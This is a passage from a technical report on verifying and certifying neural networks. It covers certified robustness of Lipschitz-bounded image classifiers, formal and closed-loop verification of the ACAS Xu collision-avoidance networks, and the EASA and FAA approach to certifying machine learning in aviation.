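| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

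The two tables list different kinds of guarantee. Changing every value by 2/255 moves a CIFAR-10 image by a distance of about 111/255, slightly more than the largest distance in the second table, so certified training still gives the stronger published guarantee for changes of that kind. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), which introduced BRONet, reports that BRONet's accuracy fell to 21.0% under attacks that could change every value by 8/255.

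### Larger constrained networks can certify more images

Hu and colleagues' results are the strongest evidence that larger networks are not always harder to verify. They kept LipNeXt at 32 layers and increased its width from 1,024 to 4,096, which multiplies its parameters by about 16. On 400 ImageNet classes, accuracy rose from 40.5% to 51.7%, and certified accuracy at a distance of 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0%. Certifying an image still took one run of the network.

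These results are compatible with the difficulty of verifying ordinary networks. After ordinary training, extra neurons can add cases to check or loosen the bounds. LipNeXt has a Lipschitz constant of 1 at any size, so extra neurons do not loosen its bound. They give the network more freedom to separate the classes, which increases the correct class's lead over the other scores and therefore the certified radius. The paper on BRONet similarly attributes the small leads of Lipschitz-bounded networks to limited capacity. The Lipschitz constraint makes a network less expressive, and extra neurons restore some of that expressiveness.

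The benefit applies only to properties that follow from the constraint. The Lipschitz bound would probably be too loose to help verify that a billion-parameter LipNeXt obeys some other rule across a large set of images. A complete verifier would then face the usual case-splitting problem, because each absolute value has two cases, just as a ReLU does.

Interval-trained networks benefit from width more than depth. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) reports that adding layers to an untrained network loosens its bounds exponentially, while widening the layers loosens them only polynomially. In its tests on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy on the training images peaked at seven layers, and the best designs were wide and moderately deep.

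Later results are more mixed. Kaulen and colleagues found that wide networks often gave the best trade-offs, but more than half of SABR's best trade-offs came from networks of standard width, especially where certified accuracy was highest. They used a shorter time limit for this comparison, which may have favoured smaller networks. Larger networks can still be harder to verify when a method relies on a complete verifier after training, as the wider network at 2/255 was in Konstantin Kaulen's competition benchmark.

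The gains for Lipschitz-bounded networks also have limits:

- **Distance.** Without extra images, raising LipNeXt from 64 million to 256 million parameters improved certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 but reduced it at 72/255 and 108/255. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small training set.
- **Data.** Extra images helped, but Brau and colleagues cite a study in which each doubling of the training set added only about 5% to certified accuracy.
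- **Depth.** On the 400 ImageNet classes, going from 8 to 32 layers raised certified accuracy from 22.4% to 26.2%. It was 26.9% at 64 layers and 26.8% at 128.
- **Design.** On TinyImageNet, an older Lipschitz-bounded network with 1.1 billion parameters certified 23.2% of images at 36/255, while a LipNeXt with 64 million certified 32.0%.

Progress in certified training has almost stopped at larger limits. Kaulen and colleagues' best interval-trained result for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 35.4%, compared with 35.0% in a 2021 paper. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks are fundamentally limited at 8/255, where special Lipschitz-bounded designs do better.

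On the full set of ImageNet classes, the 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt had 57.0% accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a distance of 36/255. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, that distance allows every value to change by less than a tenth of one brightness step. BRONet, with 86 million parameters and extra training images, reached 40.7% certified accuracy, only half a percentage point less than a network 23 times its size.

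## How has aircraft collision avoidance been made provable?

For ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, engineers computed what the aircraft should do in a huge number of situations before anyone trained a network. The networks only have to reproduce those answers. This makes correct behavior easier to define than it is for an image classifier, where proofs are limited because nobody can write down the right answer for every photograph. Researchers have tested verification methods on the ACAS Xu networks for almost ten years.

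### A table too large for the aircraft

ACAS Xu gives an unmanned aircraft one of five advisories each second. "Clear of conflict" means that the aircraft need not turn. The other four are left and right turns, either weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second). The designers modelled an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each next situation after each action. They then used dynamic programming, which works backward through the model, to score every advisory in every situation. The aircraft looks up its situation in the resulting table of scores and follows the advisory with the best one.

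That table is too large for current avionics. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, report that the raw output takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Even when reduced about 180-fold, the horizontal table exceeds 2 GB, while a recent GE flight management computer has 512 MB of memory.

Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to reproduce the scores, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Together the networks take up less than 3 MB.

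According to Katz and colleagues, each network has six hidden layers and 300 ReLUs in total. Some later accounts put 300 in every layer, but that is inconsistent with the memory figures. With 50 ReLUs per layer, a network has 13,305 parameters, so 45 networks need about 2.4 MB at 32 bits per parameter. With 300 per layer, they would need about 82 MB.

### What Reluplex proved

Developers had previously tested the collision avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties using Reluplex, which splits a neuron into on and off cases only when it has to. Some properties applied to nearly all the networks and others to only one.

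| Property | Networks | Outcome | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 hours |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 8 hours |
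| Intruder straight ahead, moving away but slower: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 3.5 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| Large vertical separation, after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |
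| Intruder nearby, after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
| Intruder far away, after "strong left": "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 hours |

Reluplex resolved 166 of the 171 combinations of network and property in about ten days of computing, proving 130 and finding counterexamples to 36. Most of the counterexamples were due to faults in the requirement. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so after a turn, "clear of conflict" can have the worst score even when the intruder is far away. The researchers judged this acceptable. The one refuted property about vertical separation revealed a real error, where the network's output differed from the table's. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

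All 45 networks are the same size, so the large differences in time come mostly from the properties being checked. The rule about an intruder approaching from straight ahead covers only about one part in 40 million of the possible inputs, and its proofs took about 11 minutes on average. The rule whose check timed out covers every distance, direction, heading and speed. Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness around single situations. For one situation, the proof took 6 seconds when the rescaled inputs could change by 0.01, and about four hours when they could change by 0.1.

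Current tools are far faster, though their speeds vary. In the times that Kaulen and colleagues list for the 2025 verification competition, the verifier nnenum found most counterexamples in little more than a second and completed two of the proofs in under six seconds each. PyRAT took 110 and 57 seconds for those proofs.

### From sensible advice to avoided collisions

Each of the ten properties concerns a single decision, but whether two aircraft collide depends on a sequence of decisions. For example, the networks never output "clear of conflict" in the head-on situations checked with Reluplex, but this does not prove that the aircraft will turn early enough to avoid a collision. Two later studies analysed the networks and the aircraft's motion together, as a closed loop.

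Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, assumed that both aircraft fly at the same altitude and at fixed speeds of 700 and 600 feet per second. The intruder flies straight and first appears 8,000 feet away. They counted any approach within 500 feet as a collision. They divided the intruder's possible positions and headings into 198,764 cells and computed bounds on everything that could follow from each cell, including the aircraft's movement between decisions. Where the bounds were too loose, they split the cell and tried again.

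After about 12 days, the analysis had proved 90.3% of the starting situations safe. The success rate was lowest, at about 75%, when the intruder came from the front left or front right. The analysis did not show that the remaining situations were dangerous. Clavière and colleagues suggest that an aircraft could switch to a more robust controller whenever it meets one of them.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, covered the full range of speeds and worked backward from collisions. They first modified the system to round each situation to a grid before running a network. The network can then receive only a finite number of inputs, so a computer can run it on each one instead of analysing its neurons. For every possible collision, the program finds the situations one second earlier that could have led to it, checks whether the networks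 would have given the required advisory, and repeats the process further back in time.

If this chain reaches a point where the intruder is still out of range, a collision is possible in the rounded system. Bak and Tran then replayed the encounter with the original networks and without rounding. They usually found a real counterexample in less than a minute, even though they assumed perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder that never manoeuvres.

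In one case, the aircraft was moving out of the intruder's path when the system turned it back. In another, the advice changed from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's direction passed from −180 to 180 degrees. These are the same direction, but the network receives them as numbers at opposite ends of the scale. Random testing would rarely have found such cases. In encounters where the altitude difference was changing, 1.5 million simulations produced an average of only 0.07 collisions.

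Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. When Bak and Tran restricted the aircraft's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they proved the rounded system safe in 32 minutes. At 964 feet per second, the original networks could still cause a collision.

This proof has a gap because it checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft meeting head-on at 1,200 feet per second each would cross the 1,000-foot collision zone in less than half a second, so in principle they could pass through it between two checks. Bak and Tran say that enlarging the sets of states could extend the method to continuous time.

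Rounding greatly reduces the computing time the proof needs. Bak and Tran report that an earlier closed-loop proof, for a simplified open-source system called HCAS, took 227 processor-hours with both speeds fixed. At the same speeds, their method proved the rounded ACAS Xu system safe in 61 seconds on a machine with 128 virtual processors, or about two processor-hours, even though ACAS Xu's networks are larger. The method only needs to run the networks, so it works for any size or type of network.

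### Correcting the network with part of the table

A Safety Net uses the same advantage to make a network agree with the table. Engineers compare the two throughout the input space and store the table's answer wherever the network's differs. In flight, the system uses the stored answer if there is one for the current situation and runs the network otherwise, so the aircraft never follows the network's mistaken answers.

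Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier study of this design, published by Damour and colleagues in 2021. It covered two aircraft at the same altitude with fixed speeds, and divided the remaining three inputs into 304,000 boxes. For each box, a fast bound-propagation tool tried to prove that every advisory the network could give was consistent with the table. Reluplex and another exact solver handled the boxes that the tool could not decide. The two best designs agreed with the table at rates of 95.4% and 95.8%, and the store supplied the rest.

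The stores took up only 162 and 39 kB. Christensen and colleagues report network sizes of 122 and 218 MB. Those sizes are hard to reconcile with the 3 MB needed for all 45 original networks, since one of the two designs had 50 neurons per layer, as the originals did.

### Checking every entry

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center built Safety Nets for HCAS and for VCAS, a similar open-source system that tells a pilot to climb or descend. They ran each network at every point on a grid instead of proving agreement across boxes of inputs. HCAS has 40 networks with three inputs each: distance, direction and heading. Its grid has 32 distances and 41 values for each angle, or 53,792 points per network. VCAS has nine networks with four inputs each: relative altitude, the two vertical speeds and the time to closest approach. Its grid has 4,053,465 points per network.

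The networks were trained on the same grid points used to check them. Memorising the answers is the aim here, because the grid contains every input the networks will ever receive. Checking a network on its training points would normally be a serious error, because it can memorise those examples and then fail on new ones.

The researchers tested three activation functions, two to seven hidden layers, and 25 to 200 neurons per layer, training each combination five times. Three to five layers of roughly 50 to 100 neurons worked best. More neurons hardly reduced the typical number of mistakes and made the results vary more between training runs. Networks with seven layers did worse. ReLU generally beat two newer alternatives. Training a network to pick only the best advisory, rather than reproduce all the scores, cut the share of entries in the store at least tenfold for smaller networks.

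The table shows the final systems. One MiB is about 1.05 MB.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Hidden layers | 3 layers of 100 neurons | 5 layers of 100 neurons |
| Grid points in total | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of store | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

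Both systems fit in 512 MB of memory. On a workstation processor, HCAS took an average of 20 microseconds to produce an answer and VCAS took 46, far less than the one second available. At that speed, running VCAS on every point in its grid, one at a time, would take about half an hour.

The VCAS figure is an average over nine networks that probably differ widely. In the design trials, VCAS networks typically left a much smaller share of entries to the store than HCAS networks, yet the share in the final system is about six times larger. A few difficult networks could explain this. Christensen and colleagues expect that choosing a separate design for each network would save memory, especially for VCAS.

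The store corrects every mistake on the grid, so the network's design affects only the size of the system. Even a very poor network would pass with a larger store. Unstable neurons do not matter either. A network with ten times as many parameters takes roughly ten times as long to run, and so does the check. Running the real program also avoids the gap between exact arithmetic and floating-point code, provided engineers repeat the check on the software and processor that will fly.

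### Does the network save memory?

Christensen and colleagues compare their systems with a table that needs 4 GiB of memory, and report that memory use falls almost a thousandfold for HCAS and more than tenfold for VCAS. But that table covers a range of speeds, while HCAS fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second.

A fairer comparison is with a plain list of the best advisory at each grid point. Each advisory fits in one byte, and its position in the list identifies the grid point. The list would take 2.1 MiB for HCAS and 34.8 MiB for VCAS, smaller than the Safety Net in each case, and it would be correct on the grid without any network.

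The store currently uses about 280 bytes per VCAS entry because it must record the situation as well as the answer. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a 17-byte format would shrink the whole VCAS system to about 20 MiB. Even in that format, the store alone would be larger than the plain list if the network were wrong on more than about one entry in 17.

Neural networks could be more useful for the full ACAS Xu system than for HCAS, because a similarly fine grid would have about 1.2 billion points per network, roughly 22,000 times as many. But the networks would have to learn a much more complicated set of decisions, and nobody has shown how many mistakes they would make. Christensen and colleagues warn that the sizes they report are not estimates for a certified system.

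### What agreement with the table guarantees

A network can agree with the table at two neighbouring grid points and give a different answer between them. The boxes in the 2021 study rule this out, because each proof covers a continuous region. Christensen and colleagues instead round every live situation to the nearest grid point, so the network receives only inputs that they have checked.

After rounding, the answer at the grid point may not suit the real situation. The HCAS grid has a direction every 9 degrees, so rounding can shift the intruder's apparent direction by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 40,000 feet, that moves the intruder's apparent position sideways by about 3,100 feet, six times the 500-foot collision radius. Errors matter less at long range because there is more time to correct them, but the grid check alone cannot establish whether the aircraft will correct them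 in time. Instead of rounding, the original system interpolates between the scores at nearby grid points.

A closed-loop proof could settle this question, and rounding makes such a proof easier. Bak and Tran's method would apply almost directly to a Safety Net, since both rely on running the controller at a finite number of points. But they used steps of 1.5 degrees for the aircraft's heading, and a coarser grid could make the proof fail.

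The table itself may also be wrong. Its designers optimised it using a model of how intruders behave, and balanced the risk of collision against unnecessary alerts, so its best-scoring advisory is not guaranteed to prevent every collision. In one of Bak and Tran's counterexamples, the system advised a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the aircraft was too slow to get clear. If the table gives the same advice in that situation, a Safety Net would lead to the same collision. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range, which would probably mean retraining the networks.

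Showing that the software agrees with the table therefore proves that it implements its specification, which is a large part of what software certification requires. Christensen and colleagues argue that such a proof meets several of the European regulator's proposed objectives for learned systems. Showing that the specification keeps aircraft apart is a separate task. Katz and colleagues cite Jeannin and colleagues, who analysed an ACAS X table directly to find situations in which following it cannot lead to a collision.

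### Why the method does not carry over to cameras

Each added input multiplies the number of grid points. At 20 microseconds per point, checking a grid with 40 values per input takes about half an hour for five inputs and more than 6,000 years for ten.

The 8-by-16-pixel camera image in the taxiing study gives the network 128 inputs. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be about 3 × 10³⁸ possible images. A coarser grid of brightness values cannot solve this, because two levels are the fewest that can carry any information.

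The method also needs a correct answer for every point. ACAS Xu has one because dynamic programming had already solved the problem, and the network only compresses that solution. Nobody has such a solution for recognising pedestrians. Developers could label a set of photographs and store corrections for the ones the network gets wrong, but those corrections would almost never apply because the camera is so unlikely to take exactly the same photograph again.

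The image generator in the taxiing study avoids part of the difficulty. It has only four inputs, and two of them, the aircraft's position and heading, determine the correct answer. Engineers could check the network on a grid of these four numbers and list its mistakes. But the aircraft could not look up its situation in that list while taxiing, because it would need to know its position, which the network is meant to estimate.

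## What do certification authorities accept when no full proof exists?

Certification does not strictly require formal proof, so a model too large to verify might still enter service on other evidence. Collins Aerospace has tried this in the United States with Recommended Cruise Level, a function that suggests altitudes to pilots. It uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs far more computation. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (a Collins employee), reports that Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operational design domain, an account of the training data and process, and test results. The two sides then agreed on a means of compliance, which is the evidence that the FAA will accept.

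The function is deliberately low-stakes, and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice, so it has assurance level D, the second lowest. More critical functions need stronger evidence, and some kinds of evidence are harder to produce for large models.

### What EASA asks of a trained model

The European regulator, EASA, set out its expectations in Issue 02 of a concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024 as non-binding guidance for early applicants. The paper extends the usual V-shaped process for developing aircraft systems, in which engineers work down from system requirements to components, then back up, testing each component and finally the whole system.

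EASA adds a second V for learning, which makes a W. Engineers first define the operational design domain, collect data, train the model and verify it. They then convert the trained model into the program that will run on the aircraft, verify that program and integrate it with the rest of the system. The table shows the main objectives for the model.

| Topic | What the developer should show | Evidence that EASA expects |
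|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | Performance on new data stays within stated bounds | Bounds stated in advance, then checked on test data |
| Stability | The model copes with fluctuations such as sensor noise throughout its domain | Test cases, including edge and corner cases |
| Robustness | The model copes with adverse conditions such as snow or fog | Test cases, including inputs from outside the domain and deliberate attacks |
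| Conversion | The program on the aircraft keeps the trained model's properties | Specific verification methods, such as formal methods |
| Requirements | The integrated model meets every requirement | Requirements-based tests on the real hardware |

Most of this evidence comes from tests. EASA also wants the performance evaluation to cover every pair of parameters that define the domain, such as rain and time of day. If ten parameters each have ten ranges, there are 4,500 such pairs of ranges, compared with ten billion combinations of all ten parameters. Covering the pairs is practical for a model of any size, but it can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine.

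EASA calls formal methods promising for robustness but says they currently appear "limited to local evaluations". It expects to need them, or something similar, to show that conversion has preserved the model's properties.

### Where size matters in the guidance

EASA says that the complexity and nature of learned models make them opaque and so "more difficult to verify" than rule-based software. It also reports that some applicants are returning to knowledge-based methods, which reason from explicit facts and rules, because of aviation's safety standards. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe EASA's position as neutral between technologies but conservative in practice. They add that a developer may need to choose a more interpretable design to meet the explainability requirement, or add other safety measures if nobody can fully explain the model.

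Model size has its clearest effect on generalisation. A developer can bound the gap between a classifier's error rate on its training data and its true error rate by counting the classifiers that training could have produced. If the parameters take up b bits, there are at most 2ᵇ of them. With n independent training examples, the true error rate exceeds the training error rate by at most

√((b ln 2 + ln 20)/(2n))

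with 95% confidence. A classifier the size of an ACAS Xu network has 13,305 parameters, or about 426,000 bits, so it would need about 1.5 billion examples to guarantee a gap of at most one percentage point. One the size of VGG16, with 138 million parameters, would need about 15 trillion. Sharper bounds exist, and large networks often generalise far better than this formula guarantees, but a developer can't use good luck as evidence.

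A separate test set avoids the problem because the developer tests one finished model that had no influence on the choice of test examples. The term b then drops out of the formula, and about 15,000 examples are enough to estimate the error rate to within one percentage point, whatever the model's size. But a safety-critical function may need an error rate millions of times smaller than that.

Large models also need more powerful hardware. EASA says existing guidance does not account for some features of graphics processors, such as the complex ways tasks running on them can interfere with each other. A developer whose model needs such a processor therefore has a second certification problem, even if the model passes every test.

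### The status of the European rules

EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June and invited comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI. It also covers advanced automation, where a human may supervise remotely or not at all. EASA still lists it as proposed, so Issue 02 remains the latest final version.

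The formal rules are also unfinished. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), a second proposal, due in 2026, would connect the general framework to the existing rules for each area of aviation.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, reports that EASA accepts that nobody can exhaustively verify every behaviour of a learning system, and aims to bound and manage the remaining uncertainty. EASA also proposes that a system which demonstrably makes flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower than usual, though never where a failure would be catastrophic.

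### The FAA and the joint standard

The FAA is using individual projects to develop general rules. Developers use existing certification processes wherever they can and agree with the FAA on new kinds of evidence case by case. Early approvals will cover only models that stop learning before they enter service.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA expects each developer to set requirements for six characteristics of the deployed model: its precision, its behaviour inside and outside its domain, its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, its sensitivity to input changes, and the completeness of its data. A mathematical proof could show that the model meets some of these requirements. For example, a Lipschitz bound limits sensitivity for every input, while tests measure it only at the inputs engineers try.

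Regulators and companies from both sides of the Atlantic are also writing a joint standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It would do for machine learning roughly what DO-178C does for conventional software. Its title was "Process Standard for Development and Certification Approval of Aeronautical Products Implementing AI" in EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025), but EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists it as "Development and Assurance considerations for Aeronautical Systems and Equipment implemented with Machine Learning". The standard is still a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

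That date has already slipped from June. The committee said in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) that it was working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA's main worry is that the draft puts too much emphasis on how developers build a model and too little on evaluating the model they deploy.

### How far applications have got

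Issue 02 allows models that learn from labelled examples up to level C, which excludes levels A and B, and models that learn from unlabelled data only up to level D. The first issue of the joint standard also sets C as the upper limit for aircraft, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that its committee has not agreed on guidance for higher levels. For air traffic control software, the draft standard would allow one level higher than EASA currently does.

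*Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) shows what an application at level C might look like. It describes a system, developed as a case study and not as an approved product, that uses neural networks to find and read airport signs. The researchers had designed an earlier version for level D. To reach level C, they used two networks with different designs, so that one could catch the other's mistakes.

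The benefit of a second network depends on how often both networks misread the same sign. If each misreads one sign in 10,000 and their errors are independent, both fail on one sign in 100 million. But both are likely to misread a dirty or badly lit sign. If the second network also misreads 1% of the signs that the first misreads, both fail on one sign in a million, a hundred times as often. Making the networks larger does not necessarily make their errors more independent, especially if they are trained on the same photographs.

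EASA says it stops at level C because it has little experience of learned systems in operation and does not yet know what evidence would satisfy some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. It started a research project, MLEAP, to look for such evidence on generalisation, data completeness and robustness. EASA published the final report in May 2024, but the limit on criticality remains.

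### Estimating a failure rate from tests

Statistical testing treats the model as a black box, so it can work for a model of any size. If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n trials without a failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n.

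The table applies this rule to the failure rates in the FAA's scale for large aeroplanes.

| Effect of failure | Usual assurance level | Highest permitted rate per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | C | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Hazardous | B | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| Catastrophic | A | 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

A hundred simulators running day and night could complete 300,000 hours in about four months. They would need 34 years for level B and 3,400 years for level A. Testing alone becomes impractical beyond roughly level C, where EASA stops, though EASA does not give this as its reason.

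The rule also depends on several assumptions:

- The trials must resemble real use. A simulator that rarely produces fog says little about fog.
- They must be independent. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so a million frames from one drive count for far fewer than a million trials.
- Someone has to recognise every failure, which requires a correct answer for each trial.
- The model must not change. If the developer retrains it, the count starts again, unless there is a good argument for carrying over the old results.

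Even a single failure raises the upper bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

Model size affects only how long each trial takes. Three billion runs of a network that takes 46 microseconds per run, like the VCAS collision-avoidance networks, would take 38 hours on one processor. A model that takes one second per run would need 95 years, though a developer could divide the work among many machines.

### Extrapolating from fewer tests

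In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a certificate based on statistical tests. An authority first sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions the certificate covers. The developer then estimates the failure rate with two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA, which need no access to the model's weights.

RoMA starts with one input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many randomly altered copies. For each copy, it records the model's highest confidence in any wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, either directly or after a mathematical transformation, RoMA uses the curve to estimate how often a wrong answer would score high enough to cause a failure, even when such failures are too rare to appear in the sample.

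This saves a lot of testing, but it relies on the extreme end of the curve, where there are few or no data. A failure probability of one in a billion corresponds to a point six standard deviations above the mean. If the true standard deviation is 10% larger than the estimate, the failure probability is about 25 times higher. A normality test on a thousand samples would probably not detect a departure from normality that far from the mean, since samples would rarely fall beyond about three standard deviations.

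Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formal guarantee fails when the data are not normally distributed, which often happens when typing errors are added to a language model's input. They report that the estimates can still be accurate. In one comparison, RoMA estimated a robustness of 94.44%, and the true value was 94.61%. The difference of 0.17 percentage points is small for most purposes, but it is 1.7 million times a failure rate of one in a billion.

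gRoMA extends the estimate from single inputs to a whole category, such as all photographs of pedestrians. It averages the results for a random sample of photographs and adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far a sample average can be from the true average. For a margin t and 99% confidence, the number of photographs needed is

n = ln(100)/(2t²).

If the failure rate t is one in a billion, the sample size n is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ photographs. A computer that processed a billion photographs a second would need 73 years, even if it tested only one altered copy of each. Levy and Perl use this failure rate in their example of an emergency braking system. They say that developers can calculate the sample size in advance, but a sample this large makes the test infeasible. The simple rule for failure-free trials requires only 4.6 billion of them at the same confidence.

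The framework is more useful for modest failure rates. With a margin of one in a thousand, it needs about 2.3 million photographs. It also makes the authority state openly how much risk is acceptable, which Levy and Perl argue that current AI laws fail to do. But the certificate covers only random changes of the chosen kind, not deliberate attacks or conditions outside the stated range.

### A simple monitor and a safe fallback

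Another approach leaves the large model unverified and limits what it can do. While the system runs, a small program called a runtime monitor checks whether the model is about to cause danger. If so, the monitor hands control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified.

Suppose a large network controls a car's speed as the car approaches a stationary obstacle. The fallback brakes the car at 5 metres per second squared, so at 20 metres per second the car needs 40 metres to stop. The monitor checks the gap ten times a second, and between two checks the network could accelerate the car at up to 3 metres per second squared. In the worst case, the car travels another 2 metres, reaches 20.3 metres per second and then needs 41.2 metres to stop.

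If the monitor takes over whenever the gap is below this total of about 43.2 metres, the car always stops in time. A complete version would apply the same formula at every speed and allow for any delay in the brakes. Because the proof covers every possible output of the network, the same proof works for a network of any size.

The proof needs a reliable measurement of the gap, which a radar might provide. If the only sensor is a camera, the monitor may need a neural network to find the obstacle, and someone then has to verify that network. Levy and Perl suggest that a monitor could also trigger the fallback in conditions the certificate does not cover, such as extreme weather. Recognising those conditions can itself be a difficult perception task.

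The system also needs a safe fallback at every moment. A car can usually brake, and an aircraft on approach can often climb away and try again. An aircraft already in a tight conflict with another may have no simple, safe manoeuvre. The monitor must therefore act early enough for the fallback to work, which can make it interrupt a model that was behaving correctly. A larger model may cause fewer of these interruptions if it is more accurate.

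It is uncertain how much credit a developer would get for such a design. In conventional avionics, independent protection can sometimes reduce the assurance level a component needs. Issue 02 does not allow this for items within an AI/ML constituent, EASA's term for the model and the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. Placing the monitor outside the constituent might help, but the developer would need the authority's agreement.

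### Caution or a double standard?

The authorities have good reason to be careful. Passing the same number of tests is weaker evidence for a neural network than for conventional software, because code coverage is mostly uninformative for a network and nobody can trace its weights to requirements. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that systems whose decisions nobody can understand or track are unsuitable for safety-critical use. It wants AI to meet the same standards as any other aircraft system.

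Aircraft already contain parts that nobody has fully verified. Delseny and colleagues compare machine learning with commercial processors. An aircraft manufacturer usually doesn't get the complete design of the processors it buys, and they are too complex for it to check every possible state. Authorities accept them on other evidence, such as testing, the supplier's records and experience in service.

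The comparison shows that certification does not always require complete proof, but a processor has two advantages over a typical learned model. Its manufacturer publishes a specification of what each instruction should do, and millions of copies may have run for years in other products. A new pedestrian detector has no such specification or service history. Authorities don't accept every processor on the basis of its specification and service history, as EASA's concerns about graphics processors show.

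Some of the evidence that EASA requests may also be unrealistic. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) reports criticism that developers can verify some of EASA's objectives only by experiment and others not at all. EASA (2026) says the effort should be proportionate to the risk and to how much people rely on the system, but this does not help with an objective that nobody can meet.

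The strongest complaint is that the limit at level C applies however good the evidence is. Issue 02 excludes a small network from levels A and B even if engineers have checked it on every input it can receive, just as it excludes a billion-parameter network that they have only tested. A developer who chooses a smaller model for the sake of proof may find the level C objectives easier to meet, but cannot yet use the model at levels A or B, where proof would matter most.
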